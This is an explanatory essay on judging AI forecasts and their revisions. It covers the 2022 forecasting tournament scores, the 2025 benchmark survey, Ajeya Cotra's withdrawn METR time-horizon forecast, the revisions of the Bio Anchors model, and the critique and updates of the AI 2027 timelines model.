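Any one of these results could have been bad luck, but all four surprised the forecasters in the same direction. Multiplying the probabilities together treats the results as independent. For the superforecasters, 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 is about 0.00003, or 1 in 32,000. For the experts, the product is about 0.002, or 1 in 500. Adding logarithmic scores is equivalent, and gives 10.4 for the superforecasters and 6.2 for the experts. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities were almost certainly bad, and the experts' were about 65 times better.

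Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the four results were independent, and they weren't. Large language models improved rapidly in these years, which could raise scores on mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension together. A forecaster who underestimated this improvement would miss on all four questions because of a single mistake.

An invented example shows how much correlation between results matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that language models will improve very quickly. If they do, each of four results has a 70% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 3% chance. Her probability for any one result is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 9.7%, which is also the superforecasters' average. Multiplying the four probabilities as if the results were independent gives about 1 in 11,000. But her actual probability that all four happen is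 0.1 × 0.7⁴ plus a negligible amount, or about 1 in 42. If all four happened, she would be unlucky, but that wouldn't be a good reason to call her incompetent.

A common cause can excuse the real forecasters only up to a point. The chance that all four results happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters (1 in 43) and 8.6% for the experts (1 in 12). Since progress on one benchmark presumably made progress on the others more likely, the superforecasters' chance for all four lies between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 43. At these upper limits, the experts' advantage shrinks from a factor of 65 to less than four.

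Multiplying the percentages also exaggerates how badly the forecasters did. Each percentage is most naturally read as the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. Even a perfect forecaster's percentages would average about 50%, and four results at 50% multiply to 1 in 16. A standard correction devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the chance that a well-calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly on four independent questions, which is about 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts. If the four results had a common cause, both figures would be even weaker evidence of forecasting error.

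The experts may simply have been unlucky. The superforecasters probably did tend to forecast too low, and there is some evidence besides the four numbers. According to Steinhardt, their first-round forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, at about the time the best score jumped to 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and at least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. Steinhardt adds that the experts may have done better in the first round only because they heard about the new result in time.

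Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, so the superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Some of their success on AI may therefore come from specialists generally expecting a lot from their own field.

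Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between its best and worst groups of participants, and the gap was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

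A reader can use the same comparison when a forecaster admits a miss. If extending a straight line through the published data would have given a better forecast, the forecaster had some special reason for departing from the trend, and the admission should explain that reason.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserve trust. If the people who forecast 2024 best had also agreed with one another about existential risk, readers would have had a reason to prefer their estimates. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

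On this evidence, people who worry about AI can't say that the superforecasters' misses on benchmarks discredit their low estimates of extinction risk, and sceptics can't say that accurate forecasters are less worried. The result also doesn't prove that track records are irrelevant to long-run questions, since only 38 questions had been answered and many had nothing to do with AI. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

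The review is also not an admission by the forecasters, because it was the institute that graded their predictions. The institute published group averages, and some members of each group must have done much better than the average, so anyone judging a particular superforecaster needs that person's own results.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better on a later set of questions. For the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, 421 people predicted where several benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

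| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

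Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The clear miss was Cybench, where the result was 20 points above the median. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but it later raised that figure to 72.6%, which doubles the miss to more than 12 points.

Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and guessed at two causes for the Cybench miss. Some respondents called the benchmark hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. A person who made only the second mistake misjudged how companies behave rather than what AI can do, so she has little reason to change her view of AI progress.

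Easier conditions may explain part of the success. These forecasters looked one year ahead, while the people in the 2022 tournament looked two or three years ahead and made their forecasts before ChatGPT. OpenAI also announced its o3 model during the survey, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had much better information. The table compares only medians with results, so it can't show whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow.

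Three other questions from the survey can be properly scored. They were about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in each of three areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

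Epoch AI counts the weapons forecast as an underestimate. That would be harsh if based only on the 30% probability, because events with a 30% chance often happen. The respondents' written explanations are better evidence. Many doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and Epoch AI judges that a later model did meet that standard. Readers can tell that the reasoning was wrong only because respondents wrote it down.

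The largest miss was on revenue, not a benchmark. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion. Here too, longer-term beliefs did not predict accuracy. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as people who expected them later.

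The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, some of whom may be repeating the errors of 2022. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the panel's forecasts vary widely. On the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, a quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to score at least 60% by 2030, far above the median forecast.

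The same panel's median date for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition of it. Similar forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, so it might be right to move these dates earlier. But a forecaster may give a late date because she thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing, and a high score on MATH wouldn't show that she is mistaken.

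### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, known for a 2020 model of AI timelines, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and publishes the best-known estimates of their time horizons. In January 2026, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

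Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She explained that the best model in January was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, then fixed a bug and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. With ten months left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

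She traced the mistake to the trend she had used. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons had doubled about every seven months. She remembered this as "two doublings a year", which turns five hours into 20, and added a little in case progress had sped up. But progress had sped up a good deal, and the data showing this were already available. Dividing one year by the doubling time gives the number of doublings, and doubling five hours that many times gives the forecast for the year's end.

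| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 1.7 | about 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 3.1 | about 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 3.4 | about 54 hours |

Cotra says that in January she took the faster doubling time since 2024 seriously but didn't calculate what it implied. It would have given 43 hours, and she had put only a 20% chance on exceeding 40. She hadn't thought much about the trend for 2025 alone. In hindsight, she thinks she would have done better to use the last year to predict the next one.

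She also noticed that she had counted growth from the wrong date. The five-hour model came out on 24 November 2025, so she should have allowed for an extra month of growth. Starting from that date raises the three figures in the table to about 19, 53 and 68 hours.

This counts as an admission of error rather than an update, because Cotra identified evidence that she could have used in January and didn't. Readers can check her diagnosis before the end of the year, since it depends only on numbers that existed when she made the forecast. The recent trend may not always be the better guide, though, because a short period contains fewer models and one unusual release can change the trend's slope considerably.

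Her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on most benchmarks, so she doesn't always guess too low, despite what the title of the post suggests. She also kept one of her most important forecasts, made in January, of a 10% chance that AI would fully take over AI research and development by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters thought this was a bit high, but after February she again thought it was about right.

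### How well anyone can measure the horizon

The February estimate of 12 hours was much less precise than it sounds. METR first finds out how long each task takes skilled people, then has the model attempt every task several times. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point precisely.

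In January, METR tried to make its estimates more precise with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon had been growing just fast enough to reach the 24 hours Cotra forecast for December, it would have been about seven hours when Opus 4.6 came out, which is inside that interval. The Opus 4.6 estimate alone therefore didn't prove her forecast wrong.

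Cotra had other evidence from the set's 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four in all six attempts. But people had completed only five of the 19 under timed conditions, so the human times for the rest were estimates. Cotra also mentions AI agents that had built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

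A later analysis helps show which of Cotra's claims are solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. For Opus 4.6, the horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Cotra's diagnosis concerns the doubling time, so it is better supported than any particular number of hours. However, ErnestScribbler warns that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, a bias he couldn't test.

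The other analysis concerns whether every doubling of the time horizon is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be careful with trends that include the early years, when models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range. It matters less for a forecast that starts at five hours.

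### Her revised guess

In March, Cotra replaced her median of 24 hours with a guess that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. This is roughly what the 2025 trend implies. Just under eleven months of growth from 12 hours gives about 100 hours if the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, and about 35 hours if it doubles every seven. Even the slower rate gives more than 24 hours, unless the true starting point was well below 12.

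Later measurements favour the direction of her revision but can't confirm the number. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. The tasks can't distinguish a horizon of 24 hours from one of 100, so the measurement fits both her old forecast and her new one.

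METR has since changed the tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

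Cotra's guess was about the kind of software task in METR's earlier set, so a horizon that METR calculates from a different mix of tasks won't settle it cleanly, whether the result is above or below 100 hours. She expected this problem and wrote in March that her colleagues might struggle to create enough suitable tasks. A forecaster can't be blamed when a benchmark stops being useful, but she shouldn't get much credit for a guess that nobody can check either.

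Cotra's admission was about METR's tasks, and it does not imply that AI had become more useful at work than she thought. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of its own research tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. On this evidence, the 50% time horizon for real research at OpenAI was probably no more than a few hours, far below the horizons on METR's chart. The technology writer Ramez Naam emphasises this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that forecasts based on them greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real projects. He may be right, but Cotra was right to judge her January forecast by METR's tasks, because those were what she had forecast.

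In August, she reviewed her other forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January, she had listed five things that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that had about a 20% chance. By 13 August, she counted two of the easier ones as done: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. She counted a third, making a simple story-based video game, as probably done. Of the harder ones, she thought AI had beaten her forecast about publishable mathematics "in spirit", although it might not yet be able to write up the paper well enough.

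Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her stated probabilities still look reasonable, because they imply that about five of the ten milestones should happen by the end of December, and three or four had happened by mid-August. She didn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, partly because she had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

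## Comparing the versions of a revised AI timelines model

Cotra withdrew her forecast of time horizons after seven weeks, but forecasts of when AI will transform the economy can take decades to check. Until then, much of the evidence about how well a forecaster reasons comes from her revisions. Some of these forecasts come from published models, which turn assumptions about things like computing power into a probability for each year. When the authors release a new version, most people notice only that the headline date has moved. It may have moved because someone found a programming mistake, because new measurements came in, or because the authors are now forecasting a milestone that is easier to reach.

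### Sorting the changes

A reader should check that two dates refer to the same thing before comparing them. The newer version may define AGI differently, or give the most likely year instead of the median. One date may be the model's raw output and the other its author's overall opinion. The conditions attached to the forecast, such as that no government slows AI down, may also have changed.

The next job is to list what the authors changed and sort the changes into four kinds:

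- A bug fix repairs a plain mistake, such as a faulty line of code or a wrong input figure.
- New data replaces a guess or an old measurement with a measurement that did not exist before.
- A new parameter judgement puts a different number on something uncertain, although the evidence is much the same.
- New structure adds, removes or redefines part of the model, for instance by letting AI speed up AI research.

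A bug fix is always an admission of error, but an update based on new data may not be, because the old number may have been the best one available. A change in judgement or model structure is an admission if the authors say the old choice was unreasonable, but not if they say only that they now prefer another.

Finally, the reader works out how far each change moves the date. The best way is to make one change at a time and rerun the model, which is possible if its code is public. Without the code, a formula often helps. If a quantity doubles every T months, multiplying its present value by k makes it reach every later level T × log₂(k) months sooner.

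In March 2026, for example, METR fixed a bug, which cut the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. That is a reduction of about a quarter of a doubling (log₂(14.5/12) ≈ 0.27). If horizons double every four months, forecasts based on that estimate move later by about one month. The confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress, so the bug mattered far less than the uncertainty METR had already published.

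A bug that inflated only the newest models' results would also have made the trend look too steep. Suppose METR had measured six doublings in two years, and the fix removed 0.27 of a doubling from the end. The doubling time would rise from 4 months to about 4.2, and a forecaster projecting five more doublings would have to move the projected date two months later instead of one.

### How biological anchors produced a date

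Ajeya Cotra built the best-known AI timelines model of the early 2020s at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, among other causes. Her draft report, published in September 2020, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. She defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. In an interview with Daniel Filan, she said she used the date when someone could afford the computation to train a single model with that effect as a proxy.

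The calculation starts with the human brain. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a synapse performs the equivalent of one to ten floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) each time it fires, about once a second. For the whole brain, that comes to around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much to run. It might not have to match a person at everything, but engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. She gave the example of eyes, which are smaller than cameras and have more megapixels.

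Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra used six estimates of the training computation, called "biological anchors". Three of them extrapolate from how training computation grows with the size of a neural network, and range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. The other three draw on the computation in a human lifetime, the size of the genome, and the computation done by all the animal brains over the course of our evolution. Together, the anchors left about 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

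She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, given growing budgets, cheaper hardware and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Her best guess for the median was 2050. The 2020 report also gave a conservative median of 2090 and an aggressive one of 2040, as *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* points out.

### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

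In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to 35% and moved her median estimate for its arrival to about 2040. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance.

| Reason for an earlier date | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough; automating almost all remote work is unnecessary | New structure |
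| The first transformative models need not learn new skills as efficiently as people do | New judgement |
| An extra anchor for scaling up language models to about the size of the brain | New structure |
| Rising investment, and AI itself, could speed up research | New structure |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | New data |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters predicted | New data |
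| Computation per dollar in 2020 was nearly ten times her figure | Bug fix |

The first item lowers the threshold. Cotra argued that AI able to automate AI research would soon lead to AI that could automate the rest of science, so the new threshold is defensible. But it means that 2050 and 2040 are dates for slightly different events. She didn't say how many years each item accounted for, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from changing the question.

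In the model, effective training computation grew 3.6 times a year, according to figures discussed below. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 1.8 years, so fixing the input bug accounts for an estimated two of the ten years.

Cotra said that the changes came largely from thinking more and talking to people, and much less from events in the world. The table fits this, since the items about events come low on her list. Her explanation is candid, but it makes the revision hard to assess, because readers can't check the quality of two more years of thought the way they can check a new measurement. A forecaster whose median can move ten years on reflection alone should have had a wide distribution from the start. Cotra's was fairly wide, and she had already published her new median as the aggressive case.

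### Which parameters failed

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He is not neutral, because he helped write AI 2027, a later forecast with much earlier dates. But he relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements.

Crox found that Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation. She was far off on algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured figure was about 200%. She also underestimated some other factors by smaller amounts. Effective computation for training grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, instead of the 3.6 she had forecast.

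Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow task, so she chose halving times of two to three and a half years. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 classifier had become easy.

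The two mistakes can be separated. Alexander describes the distance to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing 12 by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor gives the number of years needed to cover that distance.

| Annual improvement in algorithms | Growth in effective computation | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, Cotra's assumption | 3.6 times a year | 22 |
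| 68%, the 2020 paper's figure | 4.7 times a year | 18 |
| 200%, as measured | 8.3 times a year | 13 |
| 200%, with computation also growing as measured | 10.7 times a year | 12 |

Growth won't stay constant for that long, so the differences between rows are more informative than the totals. Algorithms account for eight or nine years of the ten-year difference. Three or four of those years come from Cotra's own adjustment, a judgement that went in the wrong direction. The other five come from relying on a measurement of an unrepresentative task when hardly any other measurements existed.

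This weak point was already visible in 2020, when Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted this and warned readers to treat her figure with caution. The weak points an author lists are a good guide to what will be revised next.

Crox also reran the calculation with the measured growth rates and got a median of 2030. This rerun used a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, who had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by letting AI accelerate AI research. The new inputs therefore account for 13 of the 23 years between Cotra's median and Crox's, and Davidson's change to the model accounts for the other ten. No one knows whether 2030 is right. Alexander says that it matches current opinion, which is a much weaker test than matching events.

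One commenter on the review doubted that algorithms were the real problem. He or she suggested that social pressure might have led Cotra to a respectable date in advance, and that if she had got algorithms right, she would have adjusted something else to keep it. Alexander replied that she'd had little room to do so because only one relevant study existed, but the list of changes she made in 2022 suggests she had more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, recalls putting his own numbers into her spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. The same model could therefore support dates 20 years apart, depending on whose judgement went into it, though this doesn't show that Cotra bent the result to please anyone.

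### The argument over Open Philanthropy's timelines

Yudkowsky also blamed Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy. In his 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that it had held bad timelines, citing Cotra's 2050 median as his main example, and had badly underestimated the chance of ruin. He believed that these beliefs had controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of views he considered saner. He asked insiders to prove him wrong with evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out.

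Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, was one of those who replied. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an article on his blog Cold Takes, he had called Cotra's method the best available way to reach a best guess. In 2021, he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now thinks it more likely than not by about 2031. He accepted that his old view might count as "bad AI timelines", depending on how foreseeable the change had been, so it is unclear whether he was admitting an error or only reporting an update. He added that he knew of very few people who had made equally specific forecasts that now look better, though he gave Kokotajlo credit for one exchange.

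Karnofsky also objected to judging decisions by forecasts. He had thought a 10% chance by 2036 was reason enough to act urgently, and had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only three, five or ten years remained. Another respondent thought that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. A third agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised its beliefs in 2020, but doubted that those beliefs had much effect on its technical grants. If these accounts are right, Open Philanthropy could have been wrong about the date and still have spent its money sensibly. Yudkowsky had said in his post that conceding a 10% chance did not excuse the organisation and was part of the harm. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship calmly saying there was a small chance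 of trouble next week.

The third respondent explained the late date differently from Alexander, saying that the main omission in Cotra's model was AI speeding up its own development. The measurements fit Alexander's explanation better, because effective computation had already exceeded Cotra's assumptions by 2025, when AI had barely begun to accelerate research.

Somebody else asked how Yudkowsky's own dates were holding up. In 2017, he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, although he said at the time that it wasn't very serious. Yudkowsky answered that he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, and that if she insisted on a direction, her date was too late. So far, he appears to have been right about the direction. But he published no model, so nobody can find out which part of his view was wrong, as Crox did with Cotra's.

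### The growth curve in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, along with a timelines model. The group includes Kokotajlo, Alexander and Eli Lifland, who had publicly called his own 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark poor. They first set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely year. In a footnote on the front page, they said their medians were somewhat later than the story's timeline.

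The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extends METR's trend, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. This length starts at 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and the method estimates when it will reach the level of a superhuman coder, which Lifland set at ten years of human work. The method gives roughly equal weight to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

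In June 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist called titotal published a long critique of the second curve. On this curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings therefore take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. This total approaches 45 months as n grows but never passes it, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts.

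The superexponential curve is strangely insensitive to its starting point. With 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 15-minute tasks to ten-year tasks takes about 16 doublings, which the curve completes in 37 months. If AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, which are 60 billion times shorter, it would need 36 more doublings. Those would take more than 13 years on an exponential curve, but they take eight months on the superexponential one. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond starting point in the model's simulation, which mixes both kinds of growth. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

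The original model's rationale for growth of this general kind was that someone who can carry out a 100-year project can probably manage a 1,000-year one without learning much more, while going from one day to ten may take many new skills. But this doesn't establish the figure of 10%. The model included no uncertainty about that figure, although it has a large effect on the date.

### What the authors accepted and what they kept

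Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and accepted several errors. A graph they had posted on social media did not show a typical run of the model. They agreed to remove a mistaken argument for superexponential growth, which was that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, shrinking delays would make progress look faster than it was. They also accepted that their forecasts for one benchmark conflicted with their forecasts for time horizons. They paid titotal $500 under a standing offer to people who find mistakes.

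They kept the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, as well as the idea of superexponential growth. Lifland granted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and should ideally have included some uncertainty. He first replied that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but later added a note that it plausibly would.

Readers had trouble comparing the versions because Lifland had already put a revised model on the website in early June without announcing it. The revised model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, and a chance of about 25% to 40% that they would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland apologised for not announcing the update.

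He had given the disputed superexponential curve a 45% chance of being right. He said in his reply that ruling it out would make superhuman coders by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, but that the chance would still be above 10%. The forecast also depended on other judgements. When forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own numbers into the original model, they got a median of 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028. Lifland agreed that having so many adjustable numbers was a reason to distrust the forecast.

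### Later, then earlier

The forecasts that followed moved in both directions.

| Date | Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original model | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland's overall view | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| June 2025 | Revised model | Superhuman coder | 2029 and 2030 |
| April 2025 | Lifland's overall view | AGI | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland's overall view | AGI | 2033 |
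| November 2025 | Lifland's overall view | AGI | 2035 |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead's overall view | Automated coder | Before 2030 |

Lifland attributed the July move partly to corrections to the model, and the November move to early results from its replacement. In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier, and in August it moved them slightly earlier again.

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) now forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland considers this a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts had no consistent condition. The supporting documents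 implied an allowance for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Someone who expects regulation to delay AI should therefore expect later dates than the team now publishes.

The August version also changed the model's structure. The team had found it hard to say what time horizon an automated coder would need, so it gave most weight to a new measure, "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 today. He estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when an automated coder arrives. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

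The date in this calculation depends most on the estimate of how much AI helps programmers now. An uplift of 32 at the end, the median in the team's full model, delays the date by less than four months. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings it forward to late 2027. If uplift today is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, the date moves to 2030. Better measurements of current uplift would therefore help readers predict whether the next revision will go earlier or later.

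Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. It also describes replacing an approximation that had made the model predict automated coders too early. So a small net change in the headline date can hide larger changes that partly cancel out.

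### When every revision points the same way

A forecaster who expects to raise her probability next month should raise it today. Suppose she gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036, and a study due next month is equally likely to raise or lower that estimate. If she would move to 50% after one result, she must move to 30% after the other, because the two must average 40%. In general, her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. So nobody should be able to use her past revisions to predict whether her next one will, on average, be up or down.

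The possible moves can differ in size. If the encouraging result is 90% likely and would raise her estimate only to 42%, the discouraging one has to lower it to 22%. She could make several small moves in one direction and still be well calibrated, as long as a large move in the other direction was a real possibility.

This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, and medians behave differently. If AGI had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median would always be about 13 and a half years away, so it would move one year later with every year that passed without AGI. Some drift towards later dates is therefore natural. This effect can't explain repeated moves towards earlier dates. It also can't explain Lifland's revisions in 2025, when his median moved four years later in seven months, and he didn't claim that it did.

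Cotra's chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and Karnofsky's rose from at least 10% to more than 50%. Cotra's 2026 forecast of time horizons also turned out too low. A run this short doesn't prove much, because even if a forecaster's revisions are equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go the same way one time in four. Cotra and Karnofsky also worked together and watched the same systems improve, so their revisions are not independent.

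A longer run of revisions in the same direction would suggest that the forecaster reacts too slowly. In 2022 Cotra described being tempted to revise too little, because a bigger change would make people think less of her earlier judgement, and if she kept some of her old view she might still get credit if it proved right. She also noticed pressure in the other direction, since most of her friends believed in short timelines, and in two years she had often heard that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

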